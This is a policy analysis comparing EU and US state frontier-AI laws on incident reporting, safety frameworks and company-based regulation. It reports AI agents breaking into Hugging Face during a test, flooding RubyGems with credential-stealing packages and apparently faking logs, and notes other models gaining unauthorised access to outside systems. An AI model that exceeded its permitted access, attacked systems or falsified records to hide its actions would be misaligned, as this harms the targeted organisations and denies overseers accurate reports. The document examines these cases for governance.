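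The five-day category fills a gap in the AI Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident was meant for AI systems, the products built on models, and includes serious harm to property. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The Code and the European Commission's guidelines both add serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither binds the companies or the courts, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own interpretation.

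OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain this.

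### Critical safety incidents in the three states

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). California's whistleblower rules use the same definition. Three of the definition's four categories, including the theft of model weights and loss of control, require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

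The states differ more on timing and on who receives the report:

| State | Deadline | What starts the period | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
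| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

New York's governor had wanted to copy California's rule. Legislators negotiated the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" test, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The deadline survived the final rewrite of the law, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adopted a similar test, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) quotes. The test matters because a company that must report only confirmed incidents can wait until its own investigation is over.

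California and Illinois also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states ask for much less information than the EU Code. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. According to IRMI, New York's law lists the same four items. California allows, but doesn't require, developers to amend a report when they learn more. An official could therefore receive a complete report on time and still not know which safeguard had failed.

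### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category could have applied.

KQED attributes the result partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations like OpenAI's, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably fell outside the exclusion. Writing in July, they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported evidence of faked logs, which makes it much easier to argue that there was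 deception. Snow spoke before that report came out.

It is harder to say whether the attack demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted it, because the attack fell far short of the mass injury or damage the law describes. But the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's agents had just carried out a small one. A company's lawyers could honestly reach either answer. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that officials need incident reports to judge such questions, but under these laws the developer must answer them before it knows whether to report.

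A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, because an agency that receives a report of every stolen password may overlook a serious incident. But a rule could exclude stolen passwords and still cover a model that escapes its developer's controls and attacks another company.

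LawAI recommends amending SB 53 to require developers to report events that they can observe, such as the theft of unreleased weights or an autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not anyone suffered harm. Developers would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

LawAI also proposes basing the duty on the developer instead of the model, so that a company that had trained one frontier model would have to report qualifying incidents involving any of its general-purpose models. SB 53 covers only incidents involving a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information doesn't show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. Models below the threshold will become more dangerous as training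 becomes more efficient.

A wider definition has gained support. In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In September, the governor ordered officials to propose a definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like this one. Their recommendations, announced on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting and a state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The existing definition applies until lawmakers act on them.

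### Models that only staff use

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model used only by staff never triggers this duty, however capable it is. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones in most cases, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards.

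The law partly fills this gap with a separate duty on large frontier developers. Every three months, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They can set a different schedule if it is reasonable and they tell the Office in writing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says New York and Illinois have equivalent requirements.

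The reporting duty covers "any" assessment a developer makes of the risks of its internal models, so LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those models less thoroughly. The rules on frameworks provide some protection against this, because a large developer's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must follow it.

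Few people will see the summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law and within the Office only staff with a specific need may read them. The statute allows officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but LawAI notes that it doesn't authorise them to share the internal-use summaries. Some secrecy makes sense, because a description of an unreleased model could help a rival or a thief. But Arnold and Llerena argue that these summaries are among the most likely sources of information that matters to national security, and a state emergency office can do little on its own with such information.

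This duty is also company-wide. It concerns how the developer uses its models in its own work, so it would continue through a year without training or releases if staff kept using its existing models.

### Does the EU Code cover a model that never goes on sale?

Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a Signatory's framework to take into account the models the Signatory is developing or using, as well as those it puts on the market. But the requirement for a full risk assessment mainly applies before a model goes on the market, and a model that stays inside the company may never reach that point. The AI Act itself applies to models on the EU market, but LawAI considers it less certain that the Act applies to models under development or used only internally.

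The Hugging Face attack fell close to this limit. OpenAI had not intended to release the model mainly responsible, but it released another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on July 9, during the incident. The Code requires a report even when a model is only indirectly involved, so LawAI reasons that Sol's involvement made the incident reportable and that a proper report had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report anything. LawAI suggests extending the duty to internal models whose actions have substantial effects in the EU, but is unsure whether the Act allows this.

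California is therefore stricter than the EU on regular reporting about internal models, even though its definition of an incident is narrower.

### What companies had promised before the laws

Companies had made some promises to inform governments, but these were much looser. In the 2023 White House commitments, they agreed to work towards sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Anthropic later promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, but dropped the promise in 2026. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a threshold and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. xAI said in August 2025 that it would notify law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm.

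These promises mostly concerned dangerous models or threats still to come. They set no deadlines for reporting incidents that had already happened and didn't specify what a report should contain, so most of the laws' rules on reporting incidents were new. SB 53 took the idea from a group of experts whom California's governor convened after vetoing SB 1047. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says the group recommended incident reporting as a near-term priority and the bill was an attempt to turn its advice into law.

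The law's rules on internal use had more precedent in company frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required tests of some powerful agents that only staff would use. In September 2025, a week before the governor signed SB 53, DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. California mainly added a requirement that developers regularly send the state summaries of such assessments.

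### What had become public by December 2026

OpenAI's report to the AI Office about Hugging Face appears to be the only incident filing under any of these rules that a developer has acknowledged. California has a working online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but has not published figures on its use. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

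From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law requires no similar report on the internal-use summaries. In 2026, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. The state's first annual report could therefore accurately list no critical safety incidents, even though models from three developers broke into outside systems during the year it covers.

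## How laws turned frameworks into obligations, and what they copied

Lawmakers wrote the rules on incident reports themselves, including the deadlines. For most other parts of a safety framework, California, New York and Illinois took the less usual approach of letting each company write its own rules and making it unlawful for the company to break them.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, the California Legislature requires a large frontier developer to go through four steps:

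1. Write a framework that describes how the company approaches ten topics.
2. Publish it. The company can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.
3. Follow it.
4. Make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following it.

If the company fails at any step, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty.

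The law deals with how a company works at least as much as with particular models. Only four of its ten topics are squarely about particular models: capability thresholds, safeguards, decisions to release or use a model, and outside testing. The other six concern how the company follows industry standards, updates its framework, protects weights, handles incidents, governs itself and manages its own use of its models.

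Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that a panel of outside experts will review every major release, then skips the panel. Before 2026, the consequence would mostly have been embarrassment. Now the developer is breaking the law, and the Attorney General doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous, though the developer would have been committed to less if its promise had been vaguer.

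The company can also change its framework. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the act doesn't require notice beforehand or set a standard for the justification. The company can therefore lawfully drop a promise it finds inconvenient, provided that it does so before breaking it.

The act is less forgiving about mistakes. It excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for departing from the framework. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Legislators didn't agree, though the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

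California had used this approach before in its Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which requires commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy. A site can break that law by failing to follow its own policy. Almost every site now has a policy, and many are long, vague and favorable to the company. AI frameworks may do better because there are few of them and watchdog groups and rival companies read them.

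The EU Code also requires each company to write a framework, but it prescribes much more of the content. The AI Office can judge the company against Article 55 of the AI Act. Departing from the framework isn't an offence in itself, but it could be evidence that the company is failing to assess or reduce its risks as the Act requires.

### Which companies and models the laws cover

California defines a large frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The framework duty therefore has a mixed trigger, combining a model-based computing test with a company-based revenue test.

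A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trained such a model would not need a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. But SB 53's civil penalty covers only large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for a start-up that fails to publish those facts or report incidents. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that trains no frontier model has no duties under the act.

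New York and Illinois use the same two figures. New York's version covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version of the act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs to train. Both criteria apply to the model, so New York moved from a model-based trigger to a mixed one when it adopted California's text. California had made the same change between SB 1047 and SB 53, over the objections of business groups.

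The EU's AI Act bases its trigger on the model and has no revenue test. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider can argue that a model above this threshold doesn't carry systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

All these figures will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. California's legislators considered letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, then dropped the provision. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

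### Penalties, enforcers and start dates

- **California:** The act took effect on January 1, 2026. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.
- **New York:** The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act.
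- **Illinois:** The act takes effect on the same day, but the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028. The maximum penalties match New York's, and again only the Attorney General can seek them.
- **European Union:** Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

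A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum would be €600 million. The American penalties apply to each violation, so they can add up, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company goes without a promised safeguard for 30 days, a court could count one violation or 30.

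New York and Illinois also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its major owners and its contacts. No safety framework included this requirement. Large developers must also pay the cost of administering the acts, and Illinois can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The filing requirement is almost purely an entity-level duty, because who owns a company has nothing to do with what its models can do.

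### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have held developers accountable for the results of their safety work as well as for their honesty. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 1047's main provisions. Developers would have needed safeguards before training began, including a way to shut down the whole system. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and set standards for auditors. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

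In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law focused on the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then asked for an alternative from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking caused cancer, as an example of what happens when only companies hold the evidence.

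The experts also noticed that whistleblower law has a gap for employees who report a breach of their company's own safety policy, and suggested protecting a wider range of reports.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on the report. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the central idea came from the major developers, which had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. But it found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

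In its letter of support, Anthropic similarly told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as developers with similar approaches, and warned that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes.

The letter is good evidence about where the bill came from, though Anthropic had an interest in a law that would require little of it and bind its rivals. The letter's prediction was less reliable. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise of adequate safeguards. SB 53 could not have prevented this, because it requires developers to disclose such a change but doesn't require them to keep their safeguards at any particular level.

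Legislators also weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. In the last round of amendments, they responded to opponents by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped the audits and the protection for contractors, and moved risk assessments of internal models from public reports to confidential summaries.

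### How New York and Illinois adapted California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that substantially overhauled the original, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

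The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amending bill, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that follows California's sentence by sentence, covering the same ten topics in the same order. The bill also copied California's finding about voluntary frameworks, changing little more than "reporting" to "disclosures".

The few changes must have been deliberate. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. That wording should make a vague framework easier to challenge, because a company can approach a problem without dealing with it. New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act, which might settle how much detail is enough. Its new office can share summaries about internal models with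 other government bodies, which SB 53 doesn't authorise California's officials to do.

The final version is weaker in other ways. The original act would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it included whistleblower protections that the final version lacks.

Illinois took the framework clause, with its softer verb, from California's law and the penalties and ownership statements from New York's. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the president should have been passing similar legislation but were unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together now amount to a national standard in practice, because no leading developer will build a separate model for each state.

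### How the EU wrote its Code

The AI Act encouraged borrowing, since Article 56 requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it helps to draw up codes of practice. When drafting began in autumn 2024, sixteen companies had already agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

Independent experts chaired the work and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. About a thousand interested parties could comment, and the model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. A framework written by each company was central from the first draft. The survey by Stelling and colleagues suggests that the drafters were mostly asking every company to adopt practices that some already followed.

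### Copied wording, parallel ideas and common ancestors

Resemblance alone doesn't prove that a law copied a framework. Shared wording is the strongest evidence, and the state laws share surprisingly little with any company's text. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. SB 1047 had used the same five words, and in 2023 Anthropic had called its RSP a series of "technical and organizational protocols". The phrase seems to have passed from Anthropic's policy into statute, though Anthropic may itself have adapted it from European data protection law, which has long required "technical and organisational measures". In the other clear cases of copying, the three states used one another's text and the Code took its minimum attacker from RAND.

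Companies and lawmakers developed some ideas in parallel, and companies may have taken a few from the law. Anthropic's early 2026 policy includes quarterly board updates on reports of noncompliance. SB 53, which has a similar rule, had become law several months earlier.

Much of the rest comes from older rules that have nothing to do with AI:

- The phrase "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety has been in federal whistleblower law for decades, and California reversed the adjectives. The rules on who must prove what in a retaliation case follow the state's general whistleblower statute.
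- New York's 72-hour deadline matches the one in the EU's data protection law for reporting a breach. The Department of Financial Services already gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report a cyberattack.
- The Code's division of responsibility for risk resembles the three lines of defence that banks use.

The laws therefore took their central document, the safety framework, and most of the topics it must cover from the developers' own frameworks. The duties that lawmakers wrote out in full, on whistleblowers and incidents, draw more on employment law and cybersecurity law.

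The table compares each duty with the strongest version that a developer had already adopted voluntarily.

| Duty | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and following a framework | Strengthened: the AI Office receives it | Strengthened: penalties for departing from it |
| Capability thresholds | Copied | Copied as a topic; the company sets the level |
| Holding back when risk is too high | Copied | Left out, unless the company promises it |
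| Responsible officer | Strengthened: separates managing risk from checking it | Weakened: the company describes its governance |
| Resources for safety staff | Strengthened | Left out |
| Anonymous reporting by staff | Weakened: one sign of a healthy culture | Strengthened in California and Illinois; left out in New York |
| Freedom to criticise the company publicly | Left out | Left out |
| Security programme | Strengthened: sets a minimum attacker | Weakened: the company describes its own measures |
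| Outside review of compliance | Weakened: the company assesses itself | Strengthened in Illinois from 2028; left out elsewhere |
| Company-wide risk report | Left out | Left out, apart from summaries on internal use |
| Reporting incidents to authorities | Added | Added |
| Disclosure of owners | Left out | Added in New York and Illinois |

One of these verdicts is a little unfair, because the EU and California had no company-wide Risk Report to copy. Anthropic published its first in February 2026, after both had finished writing their texts.

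The EU Code strengthened the duties that cost money, whereas the states mostly required companies only to describe how they handle them. This difference probably reflects politics as much as principle. Europe already had a statute requiring companies to reduce systemic risk, so the Code's drafters only had to explain how to do so, while California's legislators were starting again after an earlier bill was vetoed.

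### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating its own framework and therefore the law. The group said that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

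OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

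In its second argument, the Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it took the complaint. The dispute shows how a company that writes its own rules can benefit when they are unclear. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule, though it instructs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. If OpenAI's clarification materially changed what the framework required, the company should have published a revised framework and a justification, and a paragraph in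 a model's safety report may not be enough.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He is right that it requires little, but whether OpenAI broke it depends on a close reading of one clause.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, state officials turned to older laws. In August, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned the company that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The Iowa Attorney General's Office made the same argument and counted 15 states in its coalition. Alabama opened a separate investigation under its consumer-protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Neither Iowa nor Alabama has a frontier AI law.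 These general laws can cover conduct outside SB 53's narrow definitions, but they were not designed to do so, and a prosecutor would have to explain how a break-in at another AI company deceived or harmed consumers.

### The AI Office, and who signed the Code

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and interview their staff. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. None of the American state laws gives officials a comparable power over a model. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to supply information, which it may need to prove other violations.

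A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must therefore show in another way that it complies with Article 55, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the Code's copyright rules. IBM and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code. The Commission's first list of Signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

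Signing the Code brings some practical benefits. The Commission focuses its supervision of Signatories on whether they follow the Code, and must take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The Commission also promised a grace period for the first year, until its power to fine began, in which it would treat Signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith.

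### Federal proposals and attempts to override state law

The states acted partly because Congress had not, and many in Washington have tried to stop them. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned.

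Later proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would suspend certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the leading developers would face audits twice a year, more often than Illinois requires. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

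The draft House bill would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress enacted this wording, judges would have to decide whether a duty is about models or about a company. A rule on testing before release would probably be blocked. A rule against punishing whistleblowers might remain in force, since it governs how an employer treats its staff. The duty to follow a published framework would be the hardest case, because the framework covers both models and the company.

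Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes a later House bill, H.R. 9925 from July, as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. In September, senators were negotiating a stronger proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care would apply to the company, and the blocking power to one model at a time. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

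The states had prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California and New York can let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as its own.

### Does any law require a framework to be adequate?

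Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (summer 2026) that the main problem is that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. As evidence, it says that the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own commitments within two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

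ARI wants the federal government to set mandatory standards, test models before release and define a procedure for stopping dangerous ones. It points out that the Trump administration had already done something similar without any rules. In June 2026 the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI would let federal law override state law only if it met these conditions, and only on narrow subjects such as testing models for catastrophic risk.

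The criticism is right about the three state laws. California's legislature nearly admitted it in SB 53's findings, where it wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". New York copied the sentence into its own findings, and nobody can enforce the findings in either act. New York's Department of Financial Services might use its rulemaking power to demand more detail, but it would struggle to turn a duty to describe safeguards into a duty to have good ones.

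The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity, whatever they promise in their frameworks. This standard is loose, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it only since August, but it shows that some legal duties don't come from the companies' own frameworks.

The Senate's duty of care would also partly meet the objection, because a company could be at fault even if it had followed its own framework perfectly. But it would still leave much to the courts, which usually wait until someone has been hurt to decide what care a company owed. ARI wants officials to set the standard beforehand. That would protect people sooner, but the government would have to know which safeguards are adequate, and developers themselves often can't tell.

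## What changes when a duty depends on a company rather than a model

A government has to decide which developers its rules should cover, even if it doesn't know which safeguards are adequate. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that it should choose developers by the scale of their AI research rather than the properties of their models, and then regulate each company's risky activities as a whole. The companies had already written many company-wide duties into their own frameworks. Those duties could make the proposal look like a small step, but they could also be too weak to count as a precedent.

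### The argument for starting with the company

One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's premises is that training compute, the usual trigger for frontier rules, is a poor proxy for risk. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, although OpenAI had not simply trained a far larger model. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at these subjects and was almost certainly trained with less than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Such models also improve with more computing power for each answer (inference compute), which a count of training operations doesn't include.

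Training compute is also hard to count. Developers restart failed runs, try methods that don't work and use models to write training data for other models, and lawmakers have to decide which of these to count. A developer's largest model might discover a much more efficient design, and a successor built on it could be more capable and still fall below the threshold.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting abandoned experiments and repeated computation, because developers could otherwise hide much of their work from regulators. Someone then has to check the count, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures reported by companies, with no independent technical check.

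The same paper reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a fixed threshold set at the frontier would be a tenth of the frontier level after about 20 months. The European Commission says the safety chapter of the EU Code is relevant only to a small number of providers. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold within a few years.

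Another premise is that some dangers don't come from the properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include stolen secrets, saboteurs, and a developer that quietly abolishes an internal body meant to guard against such risks. They also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 partly fits this argument, because the danger came from OpenAI's test setup as well as from what its models could do.

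The last premise is that companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, whereas American law often regulates banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and a failure in one part of the company can spread to the rest. The list of leading developers also changes (xAI was founded only in 2023), but a spending test automatically covers new companies once they meet it.

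Regulating the company would also make it less important to define what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of their models, and report major decisions between those intervals.

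### The billion-dollar trigger and its alternatives

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason or adapt at least about as well as people. They offer it only as an illustration, and lawmakers could change the dollar threshold, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

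They also accept a mixed design as an intermediate step, in which a model-based trigger would bring a company under company-level rules. That trigger would still have the weaknesses of a compute threshold. California took a similar step less than three months later by combining a compute test with a revenue test.

Other writers defend model-based thresholds without claiming that these thresholds track risk closely. A few months before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, LawAI argued that governments use thresholds in every other field even though few things change suddenly at a particular number. It acknowledged that lawmakers would have to keep updating the thresholds.

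In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) supports a national register of frontier models. It would cover models beyond the government's current knowledge, whether or not they are dangerous. Developers would tell the government in confidence about each model's size, training data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. A law that regulated only how companies are run would not give the government this direct way to stop a single model.

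### Do the existing duties make entity-based law a small step?

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a middle course between simple disclosure and the kind of constant supervision that nuclear plants receive. A developer might have to adopt a risk management protocol, set up internal bodies to enforce it, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. Leading developers already do some version of most of this, so they can't easily call such duties radical.

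The proposal for regular company-wide disclosure, with extra reports on major decisions, resembles Anthropic's Risk Reports. Duties that match existing practice are easier to enact. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law.

The best counterargument is that companies accepted these duties partly because they could withdraw them. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Its board could approve a version that abolished the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, as long as the company published the new text by the day it took effect.

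Many company-wide duties are procedural, and most of them serve decisions about models. A framework can therefore be read as a set of rules about models with some administration attached. On that reading, the fact that many companies have adopted these duties is not a precedent for writing them into law.

The weakest point is that company-wide duties serve decisions about models. A hospital's hand-washing rules exist to protect patients, but they are still rules about how the hospital is run. The points about withdrawal and procedure are stronger, and how much they matter depends on the situation.

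### Four test cases

The table shows how three existing texts and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would apply to four situations. The first three situations involve a hypothetical company that has adopted the RSP's wording, signed the Code and trained at least one frontier model, and earns and spends enough to meet the American thresholds.

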